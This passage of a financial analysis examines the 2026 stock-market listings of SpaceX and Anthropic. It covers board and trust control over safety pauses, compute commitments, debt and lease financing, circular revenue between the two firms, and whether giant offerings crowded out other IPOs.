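In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also reads the filing as ruling out most of Anthropic's proposals for pacing frontier development unless the whole industry adopts them. The exception is embedding outside evaluators, which Anthropic would do alone. For investors, this means that Anthropic reserves the right to put safety before profit but does not promise to slow down while its competitors continue.

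Several of SpaceX's warnings about AI concern its finances. The company calls the commercial value of frontier models "largely unproven," doubts how long models will keep improving as developers add compute and data, and warns that its AI business may never make a profit. Anthropic's reference to humanity covers harm that could fall on people who own no shares. Each company's board would weigh such harm against revenue, but Musk can choose SpaceX's board, while Anthropic's has a legal duty to consider the people affected.

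### Does the stock market make AI companies more careful?

Supporters of market discipline want investors to use what they now know. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the filing shows who can pause a release, and that investors should test whether this authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Chakravorti's second prospectus would apply the same approach to public harms.

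Another argument for shareholder power is that guardians can make mistakes too. A critic named Fried told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's "could do whatever they wanted", regardless of the damage to its parent company, Unilever. Seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in the dispute. Fried's objection partly applies to Anthropic's trust, because ordinary shareholders did not choose its members and cannot vote them out.

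The opposing view is that shareholders mostly want growth, and that a listing makes caution more expensive. If Anthropic had held back for one month a model that brought in 10% of its third-quarter revenue, it would have lost about $565 million in sales. With unchanged costs, its operating loss for the quarter would have roughly doubled. The public would have seen the larger loss within weeks, quite possibly without knowing what the delay had prevented.

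Founder control can protect managers from some of the pressure investors put on them. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected Anthropic to spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience. That is easier when investors cannot vote the management out. Popular AI makes this case for founder control, but also warns that it leaves decisions about safety and access to very few people. Founder control would also protect founders who wanted to move too fast.

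Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter that weaken the financial objection to founder control, though they don't measure its effect on safety. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes.

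The best-known test of a safety-minded board took place at a private company. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and how he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The reasons for the dismissal are still disputed, so it may not have been a clash between safety and profit. But the episode shows that a board with full legal authority can lose if the staff refuse to accept its decision.

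That precedent is awkward for Anthropic, whose current staff may have the deciding vote on one of the trust's directors. Many employees presumably joined because of the mission, and some might back a costly pause for that reason. But they would be voting on the future of a company in which they hold much of their wealth, and they would see its share price every day.

The fall in SpaceX's shares after its August results is some evidence that shareholders can discipline a company they cannot outvote, by making it more expensive for the company to raise capital. But that evidence concerns financial performance, and it is much less clear that shareholders would ever raise a developer's cost of capital because it was careless about safety, especially if it was also growing faster.

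## How much of AI's bill public markets can pay

SpaceX's cost of capital matters because its IPO money will not last long. The offering raised $85.7 billion after fees. In the third quarter of 2026, SpaceX's capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, rockets and satellites) was $19.6 billion. At that rate, the proceeds would last a little over four quarters, not counting the cash its businesses generate. Anthropic raised a similar sum in its basic offering and has committed to spending about eleven times that amount.

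### SpaceX's results since listing

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7.81 billion | $14.58 billion |
| – AI | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| – Connectivity, mostly Starlink | $4.29 billion | $5.25 billion |
| – Space | $0.96 billion | $1.77 billion |
| Operating result | −$0.14 billion | +$2.79 billion |
| – AI | −$1.26 billion | +$0.43 billion |
| Net result | −$0.54 billion | +$4.40 billion |
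| Capital expenditure | $18.4 billion | $19.6 billion |
| – AI | $15.8 billion | Over $16.4 billion |

SpaceX's revenue beat analysts' forecasts by more than 10% in both quarters. Its AI revenue nearly tripled from one quarter to the next and overtook Starlink's (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Most of the AI revenue comes from renting data centres to Anthropic, Google and the developer Reflection AI, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report published by KSL. SpaceX's own Grok models contribute much less.

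The AI unit made its first operating profit, $431 million, in the third quarter, according to ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026). That figure leaves out most of the cost of the newest equipment, because depreciation starts only when equipment comes into use. SpaceX's AI spending in the two quarters was about $32 billion. If all of it bought chips, depreciation would eventually add $1.3 billion a quarter to costs if the chips last six years, or $2.7 billion a quarter if they last three. Those charges are about three and six times the unit's profit, so to stay profitable it needs rental income from the new chips to rise about as fast as their depreciation.

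SpaceX also plans to spend faster, with capital expenditure of $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026). At that pace the IPO money would last just over two quarters instead of four. The company forecast revenue of $33–37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, more than double the third-quarter figure. Before SpaceX gave these figures, analysts expected its capital expenditure to reach $197.4 billion in 2028, according to Gerut, and the IPO would cover about five months of that.

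SpaceX's cash and securities fell from $100 billion at the end of June (SiliconANGLE, 2026) to $90 billion at the end of September, a quarter in which its capital spending was $19.593 billion (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending*, 2026). Its businesses and other financing therefore seem to have covered about half of that spending. This assumes that the June total already included $25 billion from a bond sale, as SiliconANGLE describes it. *SpaceX revenue surges to $7.8 billion* (Gerut, 2026) lists the bond money on top of the $100 billion, in which case SpaceX used up about $35 billion in three months.

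### Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments

On 2 November Anthropic put its future purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, at $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments are spread very unevenly.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
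| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The $81.3 billion from the basic offering is 9% of the total, but more than the payments due in the first year. The over-allotment option and the private sale brought Anthropic's November proceeds to about $118 billion. It already had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If the payments are spread evenly within each period, these sums would cover them into 2029 without any revenue, though Anthropic would also have to pay its staff and other costs.

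Anthropic's compute bill will be harder to cover from 2028 to 2030. In the third quarter, the company spent about 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, a compute bill of $117 billion a year would require about $200 billion in annual revenue, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach that level in less than a year. At 10% a quarter, it would take almost three years, and investors or lenders would have to cover part of the bill in the meantime.

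Anthropic may end up paying less or more than the $895.4 billion in commitments it disclosed. About $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions or come with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in compute payments.

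The firmest part of the bill is at least $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes three cloud providers whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) divides this into $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity, so construction delays would postpone payment. In an earlier confidential draft, described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade, largely under contracts it cannot cancel, which suggests that the firm part of the bill is larger.

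### The listings beside the largest technology budgets

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan about $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, or roughly $2 billion a day, based on company figures reported by Fortune. The three largest US listings of the year were SpaceX, Anthropic and SK Hynix.

| Money raised | Set against | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, $85.7 billion after fees | Its third-quarter capital expenditure, $19.6 billion | 4.4 quarters |
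| SpaceX, $85.7 billion after fees | Its fourth-quarter plan, $35–40 billion | 2.1–2.4 quarters |
| Anthropic, $81.3 billion | Commitments due by September 2027, $70.7 billion | About 14 months at that rate |
| Anthropic, $81.3 billion | All commitments to 2045, $900.9 billion | 9% |
| SpaceX's basic offering, $75 billion | The four companies' 2026 spending, $740 billion | 37 days |
| Anthropic, $81.3 billion | The same | 40 days |
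| SK Hynix, $26.5 billion | The same | 13 days |
| All three, $182.8 billion | The same | 90 days |

The over-allotment shares of SpaceX and Anthropic would add only 12 days. So the three biggest listings of a record year would raise about a quarter of what four companies plan to spend that year. Some of the $740 billion is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Adding Anthropic's commitments to the four companies' budgets would overstate the cost of AI, because it would count many of the same chips twice. Anthropic's payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft help to pay for data centres that those companies already include in their capital expenditure.

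### What a listing opens after the first sale

A company has only one IPO, so it has to raise later money in other ways. SpaceX had sold $25 billion of bonds by early August. The $85.7 billion that shareholders had just put in through the IPO made those bonds safer, because bondholders have a claim on the company ahead of shareholders.

In October SpaceX arranged another $40 billion for Nvidia chips it expects in the first half of 2027. Elon Musk described it as debt, most of it callable, meaning the borrower can repay it early (Stanciuc, *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*, 2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX lands $40 billion GPU lease* (2026) describes the same deal as a finance lease from an entity run by the investment firm Apollo. In such a lease, the entity raises the money and buys the chips, and SpaceX's payments cover the price plus interest.

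Bloomberg reported that the aim was to keep the liabilities off SpaceX's balance sheet, according to EconoTimes. US accounting rules normally put a finance lease on the customer's balance sheet. Investors should treat the lease as debt whether or not it appears there, since SpaceX has to make the payments.

SpaceX can borrow much more cheaply than other companies that rent out compute. Shortly before the deal closed, Semafor reported an expected yield of about 7.75% on the debt secured by the chips, roughly half what investors were demanding on CoreWeave's bonds that month. Borrowing $40 billion at 7.75% instead of 15% would save $2.9 billion a year in interest.

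A stock-market listing cannot explain this gap, because CoreWeave is listed too. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs* that Musk credited SpaceX's income from Starlink and rocket launches. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips*, places SpaceX between mature companies such as Google and Meta and start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

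SpaceX also pays with its shares. It bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion in stock, an amount equal to 70% of its net IPO proceeds, and kept its cash for data centres. The purchase reduced existing shareholders' portion of the company by about 3% at the offer price. Private companies can also pay in shares, and before it listed, SpaceX had promised some to EchoStar. But sellers accept listed shares more readily because they can see the price and expect to be able to sell them.

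A listed company can sell more shares whenever investors will buy them. If SpaceX issued another 2% of its shares at the early December price, it would raise about $36 billion, enough for three months of capital expenditure at the planned rate. Anthropic would raise about $32 billion by increasing its issued shares, which exclude employees' options, by 2%. But share sales raise less after the price falls, which is when a company most needs the money. If SpaceX's share price fell by a third, the same 2% would raise only $24 billion.

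Paying staff in shares also saves cash, but the amounts are small by comparison. Anthropic's share-based pay appears to have been about $1.1 billion in the third quarter, based on the gap between its adjusted profit and its operating result after removing the donation charge.

| Source of money | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | SpaceX, by August | $25 billion |
| Chip lease | SpaceX, October | $40 billion |
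| Shares as payment | SpaceX's purchase of Cursor | $60 billion, none of it cash |
| Later share sale | 2% of SpaceX at the early December price | $36 billion, hypothetical |
| Share-based pay | Anthropic, at the third-quarter rate | About $4 billion a year |

The IPO, the bonds and the lease together gave SpaceX about $151 billion in under five months. At $35–40 billion a quarter, that covers only about a year of spending. SpaceX must also service its debt, and analysts cited by Gerut in October expected the company to owe $350 billion by 2029.

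### Anthropic's money in SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX attributes 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to "Customer B", an unnamed buyer of compute. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that this buyer is Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Customer B paid about $1.68 billion a month. That is consistent with the Bloomberg report, since it falls between the $1.25 billion in Anthropic's original agreement and the $3.1 billion that Anthropic expects to pay from December.

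If the report is right, Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter, or two thirds of the AI unit's revenue. In the second quarter it paid $1.5 billion, or about 60% of the unit's revenue. That increase accounts for half of the growth in SpaceX's total revenue between the two quarters.

The money can travel in a loop, which critics call circular financing. Investors buy Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic pays SpaceX for compute. SpaceX reports the payments as AI revenue and buys Nvidia chips for its data centres. Nvidia was one of the seven companies that bought Anthropic's shares privately in November, so some of its chip revenue goes back to Anthropic.

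Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in an AI developer. The developer spends it on compute, and the compute company spends it on chips. The compute company and the chip maker each report $1 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid yet. If customers then pay the developer $1.5 billion, the investment was ordinary trade finance, as when a brewery lends a pub the money to open. If they pay only $200 million, the developer needs another investment next year to keep everyone's revenue from falling.

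By that standard, Anthropic's dealings with SpaceX have so far been mostly ordinary trade. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion from customers in the third quarter, more than three times what it apparently paid SpaceX, and its operating loss was $0.6 billion. Investors' money lets Anthropic sign contracts years ahead, but customers pay for most of its current costs. This could change between 2028 and 2030, when the commitments are heaviest, if revenue has not grown enough to meet them.

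The loop could then spread losses quickly. If Anthropic's sales stalled, it could give notice on its agreements with SpaceX by March 2027 and leave within 90 days. SpaceX would lose most of its present AI revenue but would still owe its lenders. It would probably order fewer chips, so Nvidia would lose sales to SpaceX as its Anthropic shares also lost value. An index fund that owned all three companies would lose on each of them. Heavy borrowing makes this dangerous, because a supplier without debt can wait for new customers.

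SpaceX told the SEC's staff in June that other customers would easily take up the capacity because compute was scarce, or that it could use the capacity for its own models. As with the neoclouds, this argument is much weaker if other developers are cutting back at the same time.

Even when demand is strong, chips earn nothing until the data centres that will house them are finished. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned in October that financing pressure and late data centres could leave compute idle in 2027, and Musk agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*.

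SpaceX's forecast implies that Anthropic will account for a somewhat smaller share of its revenue. Anthropic's payments are due to reach about $9.3 billion a quarter, roughly 27% of the revenue SpaceX expects in early 2027. But the amount at risk would be almost twice what it was in the third quarter.

### Do giant offerings drain money from other companies?

Before SpaceX listed, Reuters described the coming offerings as a test of the US market's depth. An investor who buys $1 million of new SpaceX shares has to use savings, sell other holdings or pass up another company's offering. If enough investors do this at once, smaller companies may find no buyers for their shares.

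Adding Anthropic's offering to the mid-July total brings US IPO proceeds for 2026 to about $235 billion, far above the 2021 record. If the largest IPOs had crowded out others, the number of other offerings should have fallen sharply around the same time.

| 2026 | Very large deal | Elsewhere in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | SpaceX raises $75 billion | 47 other IPOs raise about $30 billion |
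| July | SK Hynix raises $26.5 billion | Weak debuts by Csquare and Standard Nuclear |
| September | None | Companies postpone or withdraw six sizeable offerings |
| Early October | SpaceX seeks $40 billion of chip financing | Firmus cancels a $5 billion IPO in Australia |
| November | Anthropic raises $81.3 billion | The Nasdaq falls 10% in a week |

The second quarter is strong evidence against the worry that giant offerings crowd out others, since other companies raised so much alongside SpaceX. September was the worst month for postponements but had no giant offering, and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates that month. However, some investors may have been saving money for Anthropic's listing, which they expected in the autumn, so a giant offering may still have contributed to the postponements.

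The fall in November is harder to explain. Anthropic sold about $94 billion of shares to the public that week. A 10% fall in SpaceX alone would erase about $195 billion, so cash moving into Anthropic cannot by itself explain a fall of that size across the Nasdaq. But share prices often move by much more than the money that changes hands, and the offering may have added to a decline that had other causes.

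A narrower version of the worry fits the evidence better, because the AI deals that faltered in September were mostly small. Until SpaceX and Anthropic listed, investors could bet on frontier AI developers only indirectly, by buying shares in their suppliers or backers. Now they can buy shares in the developers themselves, so some suppliers have probably lost buyers for their own shares.

The pressure was more severe in the debt market. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue beyond AI data centres, and that he expected many neoclouds to fail or merge. This view serves his interests, since SpaceX competes with those companies, but the jump in CoreWeave's bond yields supports it.

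SpaceX's $40 billion deal must have used up some of the money available for chips, but it was probably not the main reason for the squeeze, because SpaceX had trouble borrowing too. Turmoil in the credit market reopened the talks over its terms in late October, which suggests that lenders had become more nervous about AI debt in general.

### Are public investors buying near the peak?

Insiders know a company better than outsiders do, and they choose when to list it. A rush of listings can therefore mean that insiders think prices are high. Private investors had also collected the early gains. Excluding the money raised in the offering, the offer price valued SpaceX about 35% above its February valuation. Anthropic's value, including employees' options, was about 40% above the valuation in its May funding round.

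Yet insiders sold very little in the SpaceX and Anthropic offerings. All the shares SpaceX sold were new, and existing holders supplied about 2% of those in Anthropic's basic offering. Insiders kept most of the risk, at least until their lock-ups end. Forgent fits the warning better, because its private-equity owner sold most of the shares in that offering and buyers at the offer price had lost money by early December.

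Share prices have not settled the argument. On 4 December, SpaceX's shares were 2% below their offer price, leaving buyers in the offering down about $1.9 billion. Anthropic's shares were about 45% above their offer price, leaving buyers up about $42 billion. Ten days earlier, Anthropic's buyers had also been down.

SpaceX's revenue growth is better evidence against a bubble. At the offer price, the company was worth 95 times its 2025 revenue. In early December the share price was close to the offer price, but the company was worth about 31 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If SpaceX meets its forecast for early 2027, the multiple at that share price will fall to about 13.

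The offer price now requires slower growth too. On the assumptions used earlier for the dispute over that price, SpaceX needed revenue of $458 billion in 2035, which meant growing 38% a year from 2025. Starting from the forecast for early 2027, it would need to grow only about 15% a year.

That calculation probably understates the shares' risk. It assumes that investors will still pay ten times revenue in 2035, which is generous for a business whose chips wear out or become outdated within a few years and whose customers can leave with 90 days' notice. It also assumes that SpaceX will issue no more shares, although it has already used many to buy Cursor, and it leaves out the debt that must be repaid before shareholders get anything.

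So far, SpaceX's AI spending has exceeded forecasts by more than its revenue has. *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was 14.6% above analysts' expectations and AI capital expenditure was 47.5% above. Analysts then raised their 2026 forecasts by 14% for revenue and 39% for AI spending. The shares fell 14% the day after the results, even though profits had also beaten expectations, so public investors were evidently taking the cost into account.
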